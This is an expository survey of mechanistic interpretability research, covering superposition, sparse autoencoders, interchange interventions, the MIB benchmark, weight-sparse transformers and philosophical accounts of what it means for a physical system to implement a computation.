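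The trained weights fit this account closely. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variation in the input weights and over 98% in the output weights. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. For one frequency, neighbouring phases were 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons if they cover the whole circle. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in 150 other transformers. They also used the integral to bound the MLP's error without running all 3,481 input pairs.

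The main problem here is a size limit that counts neurons. Disjointness is less of a problem, because most neurons are used for one frequency and the groups hardly overlap. After the ReLU, two directions are enough for each frequency, one with weights proportional to cos(2φ) and the other with weights proportional to sin(2φ). But the network needs many neurons to compute what those two directions carry. An MLP layer can therefore have a privileged basis even though no single neuron carries the variable.

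More recent work explains why the phases must vary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 neurons with p = 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases within each group were almost uniform. For their proofs, they replaced ReLU with squaring. If α = ka + φ and β = kb + φ, a neuron computes

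(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

Only cos(α + β) supports the right answer. Multiplying by cos(kc + 2φ) and averaging over all phases removes the constant and cos(α − β). The terms in 2α and 2β remain, but each gives a wrong answer, 2a or 2b, only half as much support as the right answer, so the right answer still has the most support. He, Wang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among noisy neurons.

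The phases don't have to be carefully arranged if the network has enough neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right sum with probability tending to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron as active for an approximate coset, roughly a set of evenly spaced numbers, that contains the answer. One neuron can therefore narrow down the answer, but identifying it takes many neurons.

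Networks can also differ in how they carry out this algorithm. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied, the factor that depends on a − b weakens the scores for some pairs of numbers. Researchers call networks with this dependence "pizza" networks and those without it "clock" networks. One measure, which is higher when the right answer's score depends less on a − b, was 0.17 for a pizza network and 0.85 for a clock network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), it was at least 0.976 for every network tested.

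### Three features in two neurons

Rotations cannot help when a network has more variables than dimensions, as in the earlier case of three features that share two neurons. Their directions, 120 degrees apart, can be

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. If later layers read the first feature along its own direction, they obtain

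x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃,

and the other two readings have the same form. The terms with −½ are interference.

| Features present | Activations | Three readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes the interference completely when one feature is present. When two are present, their readings are half as large as they should be, and when three are present, the readings are zero. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only 0.03% of inputs.

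Interchange interventions can fail even when the network reads its features correctly. Suppose later layers treat a reading above 0.4 as "present", which gives the right result for any one or two features. Suppose also that the base contains only the second feature and the source only the first. Swapping along the first direction should produce both features, but it changes the activations from (−0.5, 0.87) to (1, 0.87), which lowers the reading for the second feature from 1 to 0.25. This is below the threshold, so the network misses the second feature, which it would detect in an ordinary run with both features present.

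The disjointness requirement causes the problem here. Limiting how many dimensions each variable can occupy does no harm, because each feature needs only one direction. But if every variable must have at least one neuron of its own, n neurons can hold at most n variables, and the same limit applies to n rotated coordinates.

Shi and colleagues describe an even smaller case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

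### Computing with shared neurons

Storing many features in few neurons is easier than computing new features in them. A standard test case is to compute "x and y" for every pair of features. If each pair had its own neuron, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a much cheaper method. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and have it compute

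ReLU(number of present features in its subset − 1).

A neuron is active when at least two of its features are present. Later layers compute whether x and y are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose we use 8,000 neurons and connect each to 5% of the 1,000 features. Each neuron then connects to about 50 features, which form about 1,225 pairs, and each pair shares about 20 neurons. If x and some third feature are present but y is absent, a neuron for the pair (x, y) is wrongly active only if it also connects to the third feature. About 5% of them do, so the average over the pair's neurons is about 0.05 instead of 0. If x and y are both present, the average is at least 1.

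The supports are small, about 20 of 8,000 neurons each, but they overlap heavily. This network would therefore satisfy a size limit but violate a rule against sharing neurons.

If the m features have their own neurons, the number of neurons this method needs grows only as a power of log m. If the features are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m according to the paper's theorem, although the abstract gives m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough MLPs with random weights already make the "and" of every pair of features readable. Being able to read an "and" from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

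Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves a minimum size for networks that can perform any task in a large family, depending on their weights. One such family is all the ways to rearrange m features. Each of the m! rearrangements needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is about 18.5 million bits for a million features. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so at 8 bits per weight, a single layer would need at least about 1,500 neurons.

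n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features in such families, but the number they can represent grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come within a logarithmic factor of the limit. The limit does not apply to computing every pair, because that is one fixed task and not a family.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on how many errors are acceptable. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store m features along random directions, with k present at a time, and give every pair of features its own unit to read the result. They compare two standards: the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero, or the probability that every output is right must approach one. The first can require more dimensions, because a rare input can produce many errors at once. For a million features, which form about 500 billion pairs,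 with ten present at a time, their formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on the standard and whether the units' thresholds are optimised.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show what suitable weights can do, but training may not produce them. In a test that Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025, a network with 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. Most inputs are zero on any one example, and the others lie between −1 and 1. Ignoring an input gives a mean squared error of 1/6 whenever that input is active, so a network that computes 50 outputs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

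Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. They showed that the network's design had accidentally mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without the mixing.

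A different measure of error changed the result again. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one output perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so ignoring one output is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing neurons between the two outputs is better.

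With squared error, the network again learned half of the outputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to that of the second input in every pair they tested. The particular neurons mattered little, since a simplified network with an artificial code of five neurons per input had 1.12 times the trained network's error. The computation is approximate, because the outputs are systematically too small.

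This is good evidence that training can produce small supports that overlap. No rotation could give 100 variables separate supports in a layer of 50 neurons. But language models are usually trained on cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of solution they learn.

The evidence from language models is indirect. In theory, a network computing in superposition must suppress interference without suppressing its features, so it should respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They obtained candidate directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They moved activations in an early layer and measured the response near the end of the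 model.

They modelled the response as depending on

w₁|c₁|ᵖ + w₂|c₂|ᵖ,

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of movement along two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, an even mixture has the same effect as a single direction. A larger p means that the mixture must go further to have that effect. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for the candidate features and about 2 for random directions. With equal sensitivities, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture must go only about 5% further. The result fits the prediction, but it does not show that the models have more such directions than dimensions, or that they compute new features with them.

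### Copies and backups

Some networks hold the same variable in several places. One copy may take over only when another fails, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, for example, backup name-mover heads become more important when researchers disable the main heads that copy the right name.

In a simplified version, a main head writes m, which equals V and is either 1 or −1. A later backup head receives V by another route and writes

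b = r(V − m),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the repair. The network answers according to the sign of m + b. In an ordinary run, m equals V, so b is 0 and the backup appears to do nothing.

If V is −1 in the base and 1 in the source, swapping the main head sets m to 1. The backup then writes −2r, and the total is 1 − 2r. If we instead remove the main head from a run where V is 1, the backup writes r.

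| Repair strength r | Total after swapping the main head (should be positive) | Total after removing the main head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

When r is 0.3, the main head is sufficient but not necessary, like the stronger copy in the earlier example with c₁ and c₂. When r is 0.7, swapping the main head alone fails, so the experimenter must swap both heads. A limit of one head would accept the first network and reject the second, although only the main head contributes in ordinary runs of both.

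Trained models show both effects. In Llama-70B, some heads counteract a swap, and in Llama 3.1 8B, six redundant neurons control the word after "an".

The size limit causes the problem here, and the problem depends on what the limit covers. If one small sufficient support is enough, extra copies cause no difficulty when repair is weak, but the assignment may be incomplete. If the limit covers every place that holds the variable, each copy counts towards it, and a network could fail the requirement just because it has backups. Rotating one layer does not solve this, because the copies may be in different layers.

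If we swap the variable in the residual stream after the last head has written to it, we don't have to search for each copy. The stream then contains the total, m + b, so one swap covers both heads. But a limit on the number of neurons is hard to justify there.

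## Does a new basis or a sparser network make the requirement easier to meet?

Limiting how many neurons a variable may occupy rules out variables that a network spreads across many neurons or stores in superposition. One response is to keep the limit but count learned features instead of neurons. Another is to train a network with so few connections that it can't easily spread its variables out.

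### Counting features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of features from a large dictionary. In the standard design, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets it out, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder uses these numbers to approximate x:

h = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Dh + b.

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

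‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |hₘ|),

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once.

Take the earlier layer of two neurons that holds three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE uses these directions in both A and D, with a and b set to zero. Let the base contain only the second feature and the source only the first. Replacing the first feature's activation in the base with its value in the source changes h from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). The decoder turns this into (0.5, 0.87), which are the activations the network has when both features are present. Swapping along the first direction without the SAE gave (1, 0.87), and the network missed the second feature.

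The SAE therefore gives each of the three variables its own coordinate, which no rotation of two neurons can do. Englberger and Dhami describe training an SAE as searching for a space in which the concepts line up with the coordinates.

The reconstruction is not always exact. If two of the three features are present, the encoder reads each as 0.5, and x̂ is half as long as x. Researchers can keep the error, x − x̂, and add it back after the swap. Swapping feature i then adds

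(hᵢ in the source − hᵢ in the base) × dᵢ

to the base's activations, where dᵢ is the feature's direction.

Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a dictionary of sparse features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation, while an SAE only describes activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, caution that circuits built from learned features may reflect the chosen features as well as the model's own mechanisms. A variable may occupy a single feature in the transcoder even though the original MLP computes it in some other way.

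### Fixed and fitted bases

A large dictionary adds little freedom if researchers fix it before they choose the algorithm. There are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to pick five features from a dictionary of one million. If each test again rules out half the wrong sets, about 93 tests leave one wrong set. The earlier figures were 53 tests for five neurons in a layer of 4,096, and 4,095 tests for a single direction. Training 100 dictionaries and keeping the best would add only about seven tests.

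DAS instead fits the direction to the algorithm's predicted outputs, so training can choose almost any direction, even when limited to one dimension.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) train a subspace without giving it any correct answers. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four option labels and states that a swap should transfer the model's own preference among the four positions. Training still adjusts the subspace until swaps have the declared effect, so the basis is not fixed and depends on the hypothesis. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because a successful match with a non-linear map would show less.

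A fixed dictionary also makes parasite features harder to produce, since nobody can rotate two unrelated directions together after choosing the variable. But the dictionary's directions must be accurate. In the two-neuron example, g encodes gender as −3 or 3, and n makes the verb plural when it rises from −1 to above 0. Suppose a correlation in the SAE's training text tilts its gender direction by 10 degrees towards n. A swap that changes g by 6 then raises n by 6 × tan 10°, or 1.06, which makes the verb plural.

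### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on shared tasks. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the benchmark and the first entries from a community competition. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and five kinds of task:

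- indirect object identification;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?";
- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions;
- RAVEL, which asks for a city's country, continent or language.

In the track for locating variables, participants submit a map into new coordinates, its inverse, and the coordinates that hold the variable. The table gives the score, IIA, as a percentage for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. In the rows for neurons, principal components and SAE features, a trained mask selects the coordinates.

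| Coordinates | Continent | Country | Language | Carry in addition | Answer's label | Answer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 94 | 77 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 86 | 66 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 80 | 58 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 | 65 | 53 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 77 | 46 |

SAE features scored below neurons on all six variables, and the same was true in Gemma 2 2B. When only the best layers are compared, SAE features scored higher than neurons in three of the twelve cases, each time by one point.

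This is a poor result for SAEs, but it does not show that they make supports larger, because the scores measure accuracy, not support size. The supports can be large. When Chang and colleagues followed the benchmark's setup for Gemma, they allowed up to 1,152 dimensions, half the width of the residual stream. The benchmark also calls any coordinate of a vector a neuron, even in the residual stream, where the axes are mostly arbitrary. In MLP layers, where neurons form a privileged basis, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features were similar in size.

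DAS beat the neuron masks by 5 to 11 points. Some of that lead may come from finding variables that are spread across neurons, and some from being free to fit the basis. Running each method on a random network would help separate these two effects.

A middling score is also hard to interpret by itself. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 model to compute (A and B) or C. DAS found a place in the model that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. The match worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so that the answer was just C. The overall score doesn't show that the match was nearly perfect on one group of inputs.

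### Changes to the leaderboard

One team entered two extensions of DAS in the competition's variable track. One added a tanh function, which squeezes large values, and the other added a small MLP during training. In Llama, the tanh version raised the scores from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. For the carry, it scored 53, one point below DAS. The MLP version did about as well as the tanh version on the three city variables.

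Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps might find variables the model does not have, and call for more controls. Given the experiments on parasite features, a higher score for the carry would not be enough to show that the model has that variable.

More recent results suggest that a basis can do well without being fitted to the algorithm. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activation space of Llama and Gemma into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions. They fitted the regions to 100 million activations from general text, without reference to any algorithm. On MIB, this basis outperformed SAEs, beat neuron masks on five of eight tasks and was often competitive with DAS. The map is non-linear, because the relevant directions depend on the region, but it was not fitted to the algorithm's predictions. Its success is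 therefore better evidence than an equal score from a non-linear map that was. Muratore and Mathis also matched DAS on MIB, using a fitted linear subspace.

MIB's other track scores circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. One of its measures is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal of 1. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best entries 0.02. For the harder ARC questions in Llama, the best score was 0.18. Arora and colleagues later tested RelP on this measure in Llama, and it came first on three tasks and second on two. *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) reported the top position on the track's leaderboard and extended the benchmark to circuits of MLP neurons and SAE features.

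### What a learned dictionary can miss

An SAE may fail to represent a variable at all. Suppose it reproduces 95% of the variance in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly, the SAE's error would contain as much variance as about 205 dimensions. A variable that needs only one dimension could easily lie in that error, and then no set of features would pass the test. If only part of the variable lies in the error, adding the base's error back after a swap leaves that part unchanged.

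The dictionary can also divide a variable among several features, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger one has separate features for plural animals, plural people and so on. The number of features a variable needs therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network. Shafran and colleagues found a similar effect with their regions. A broad concept such as emotion occupied several neighbouring regions, and regions became narrower when the researchers used more of them.

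The penalty on activity causes a related problem, feature absorption. Suppose a network marks every plural noun along a direction p, and marks the word "dogs" along a perpendicular direction q. Both directions have length 1, so "dogs" produces the activations p + q. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

- a "plural" feature along p and a "dogs" feature along q, each with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ;
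- a single "dogs" feature along (p + q)/√2 with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

A sparse autoencoder can represent "dogs" with two features, "dog" and "plural", or with a single "dogs" feature. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours a "plural" feature that is active on other plural nouns and inactive on "dogs".

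An interchange intervention can then fail even though the network has one direction for plurals. If the source is "The dogs" and the base is "The parent", the "plural" feature is 0 in both, so swapping it changes nothing. Adding the "dogs" feature to the support fixes this pair, but the swap now also copies q, which is unrelated to number. If the features for 100 nouns have absorbed the plural direction in this way, the variable needs 101 features. A limit of five features would exclude a variable that the network stores in one dimension.

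### Dictionaries for random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features are easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features consistently scored higher than the baselines, even when scored on randomly chosen pieces of text.

A high interpretability score does not show that the network learned the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The score measured how well a language model could use its own description of a feature to judge whether highlighted words activate that feature. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, and the SAEs reconstructed their activations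 about equally well. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, which brought the scores close to chance.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, which suggests that they represent more abstract properties. The gap in scores was also larger in the smallest models. One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and random layers largely preserve that structure.

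A feature for the word "dogs" may exist in an untrained network. An interchange intervention is a harder test to pass, so fixed dictionaries should produce fewer false matches on random networks than the RevNets did. Heap and colleagues compared descriptions and reconstructions, which does not test this prediction.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the network itself instead of how it is described. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The network started dense, and the share of non-zero weights shrank over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

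A sparse network has few non-zero weights, and spreading a variable out uses more of them. A neuron needs 100 weights to read a variable from 100 coordinates of the residual stream, but only one to read it from a single coordinate. Sparsity also makes the stream's coordinates special, because rotating the stream would fill the weight matrices with non-zero weights. A limit on how many coordinates a variable may occupy is therefore much easier to defend in a sparse network than in an ordinary one.

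To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training text. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

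The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects that a string has opened. A second neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. So the variable "which mark opened the string?" has a support of one neuron in that layer.

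Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and stores the result in one coordinate. The researchers predicted that long lists would confuse the model because averaging over more tokens dilutes the signal. Two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Long lists did confuse the model, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. But this description of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and more complex tasks still involved nodes that serve several purposes.

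A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in two sparse models and compared them with weights in dense models. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

### The cost of sparsity

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

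Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Part of the reason is that an H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can handle scattered non-zero weights. The researchers do not expect sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones.

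### From the sparse model back to the dense one

A sparse model trained from scratch shows that a network can do a task with small, local supports, but not that a dense network does it that way. Although the two kinds of model predict the same tokens well or badly, and both made errors on the long lists, different algorithms can produce similar behavior.

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models to imitate a particular dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge connects the two models. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate conversion, as well as any difference between the dense model's output and that of hybrids, which begin in one model and finish in the other.

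The bridges let researchers test a variable from the sparse model in the dense one. If a coordinate changes by δ in the sparse model, the bridge adds δ × r to the dense activations, where r is the decoder's direction for that coordinate. In a four-layer dense model, changing the sparse coordinate for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" sharply raised the probability of closing the string with a single mark. Changing a coordinate that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

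These results support a limit on how many dimensions a variable occupies more than a limit on how many neurons it involves. A single coordinate in the sparse model becomes a single direction in the dense model, and that direction may involve every neuron. The bridge was trained on general text before anyone chose the variable, so the direction was not fitted to the two tasks. But the researchers picked both coordinates by hand, and the dense model does not necessarily use a direction that can steer its output. A stronger test would measure IIA in the dense model for many variables, including some that the sparse model does not use.

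## Is local support part of what implementation means, or only evidence for it?

Researchers could require local support for two reasons. It might be part of what implementing an algorithm means, so that a network without it doesn't implement the algorithm. Or it might only be evidence, so that finding it makes a match between the network and the algorithm more credible, but not finding it proves little. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated the closely related question of what makes a physical object, such as a computer or a brain, carry out one computation and not another.

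### Putnam's rock

According to computational theories of mind, a system has a mind because it carries out the right computation. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked these theories by arguing that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

The argument concerns finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock for seven minutes. Outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Let s₁ be the set of conditions it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. We then define

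a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we translate a as A and b as B, the rock has done what the automaton does. Grouping the rock's states differently matches it to other automata. As with an unrestricted alignment map, the match comes entirely from the choice of grouping.

### Why counterfactuals are not enough

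Chalmers objected that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence, whereas an implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. If the surroundings had been slightly different, state a should still have led to state b. If the automaton has further states that it did not reach this time, the object needs states that would follow one another as the automaton's do.

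He then showed that any object with a clock and a dial meets these demands, and so implements every finite automaton that receives no input. A clock is a part that reliably runs through a fixed sequence, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each combination of clock reading and dial position has a known successor. We can therefore assign one run of the automaton to the first dial position, a run from an unvisited state to the second, and so on until every state is covered.

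Automata with inputs are harder to implement, because one state can have several successors, depending on the input. An object can still meet this requirement if it has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime but outputs 0 either way. If the first machine keeps a list of its inputs, we can calculate which state the second would be in after each list, and label the list with that state. With a dial for any states this leaves out, the first machine counts as implementing the second. In general, an object with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour.

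In Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the assumption that no layer loses information about the input has the same role. It makes every layer an input memory, so a translation function can look up the input and calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have.

Chalmers's automata have a single undivided state, so they have no separate variables to swap. In a network, a swap can combine the values of two variables in a way that no input produces, and a record of the inputs then doesn't determine what the network will do next. Sutter and colleagues' theorem therefore also requires that every output be reachable and that the map be able to choose which activations correspond to each combination. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

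### Separate regions for separate components

Chalmers's solution was to divide the state into components. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list such as [S¹, S², S³], and each component's next value can depend on the current values of all the components. He stipulated that each component correspond to a "distinct physical region" of the system, "although there are other alternatives".

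This rules out the simple input memory. Suppose three regions each keep their own list of inputs. The first region's next state depends only on its own list and the new input, but the automaton may require it to depend on the other two regions as well. If we combine the first region's state from one run with the other regions' states from another, the system will almost certainly continue incorrectly. Interchange interventions test for the same kind of failure.

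One false implementation remains, in which each region copies the complete contents of all three regions at every step and adds the new input. Each region would then contain all the information it needed, but it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could work this way, but he still thought it should not count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the states to be causally relevant, and left the details open.

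The growth is not an obstacle in the idealised networks of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because a single real number has unlimited digits and can store any amount of information. On a real computer, each activation has a fixed number of bits, so the growth is still partly an obstacle in practice. This may be one reason the alignment maps for the smallest Pythia models needed higher numerical precision.

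### What if the regions overlap?

Chalmers also considered whether components could share a region. He concluded that they must be independent in some sense, because otherwise dividing the state into components achieves nothing.

For example, the four positions of a dial can be read as the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first component is 1 when the dial is at position 3 or 4, and the second is 1 when it is at position 2 or 4. Under this reading, a motor that turns the dial through the right sequence implements an automaton with two interacting components, although the dial has only one moving part. The same relabelling turns any implementation of an undivided automaton into an implementation of one with components, so the input memory would again count as an implementation.

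But Chalmers doubted that separate regions were the only way to make components independent. A computer with virtual memory may move a piece of data between physical locations and track it with a pointer. The data remains a single component although it has no fixed region. He therefore offered his conditions as sufficient for implementation and left open how far one could loosen them. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* quotes a 2012 passage in which Chalmers acknowledged that the spatial condition excludes some reasonable implementations.

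His condition also does not limit a component's size. A component may fill half of the system, as long as no other component uses that half. The condition resembles the rule in constructive abstraction that supports must not overlap, and it gives no reason to limit a variable to a few neurons.

### Independence without separate places

According to Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012), the most important part of Chalmers's account is the requirement that components be independent. Without it, one could pack any list of components into a single number. For example, (2, 1) could become 2² × 3¹ = 12, and (1, 2) could become 2¹ × 3² = 18. An automaton with components would then be an undivided automaton written in a different notation.

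Sprevak argues, however, that components can be independent without occupying separate regions. Radio signals can share the same space at different frequencies. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through the same tube of mercury, distinguished by their delays. Similarly, two variables that lie along perpendicular directions in a network layer can each involve every neuron and still change independently.

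Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. If we divide an object into touching regions and treat their borders as inputs and outputs, we can apply Putnam's argument to each region. He says this construction is not hard to extend to situations that did not arise, but he doesn't show how. Chalmers's calculation suggests that it is hard, because each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states in the others. The radio and mercury examples are therefore more convincing than this construction.

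Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step, and that finite ones without inputs still have trivial implementations. The first objection also matters for neural networks, because an algorithm may have one variable with a small, local support and do almost all the remaining computation in one unexplained step. Finding the variable then explains little of what the network does.

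### Which physical states count as the same value?

Putnam's argument also depends on treating very different physical states as one. Peter Godfrey-Smith gave another example of this in 2009, which Schiller recounts. A drinks machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a drink for 15 cents, so it must keep track of whether the customer has paid 0, 5 or 10 cents. Suppose we drop the coins into a bucket of water instead. Each coin leaves the water in a new state and makes a unique pattern of ripples. Someone who knew in advance what ripples every sequence of coins would make could build a device that sorts the patterns into three groups and does nothing for the first, releases a drink for the second, and releases a drink and 5 cents in change for the third.

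The bucket and the device together would sell drinks correctly, but it seems wrong to say that the water keeps track of the money. The device is like an unrestricted alignment map, which also depends on knowing exactly how the system will respond.

Godfrey-Smith, quoted in Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, suggested requiring that different variables correspond to independent parts and that the states grouped under one value be physically similar.

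Requiring similarity would rule out the earlier false match between the two-neuron network and the variable D, which is true when u and v differ. That match assigns h₁ to D. On the four inputs, h₁ is −0.34 or 0.94 when D is true and 0 or 0.60 when D is false, so the two "true" values are farther apart than any other pair. But the requirement would also rule out the correct assignment in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality. In that network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean that the left pair differs, and (0, 0) means that it matches. The two "differs" states are 1.41 apart, while each is only 1 away from the "matches" state.

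Schiller's swapping constraint handles this case better. Under this constraint, two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could exchange them without changing the organisation of what the system does next. In the hand-built network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass because the next layer depends only on their sum. The bucket should fail because exchanging two states of the water that both stand for "10 cents paid" would change the later ripples, and the device would no longer sort them correctly.

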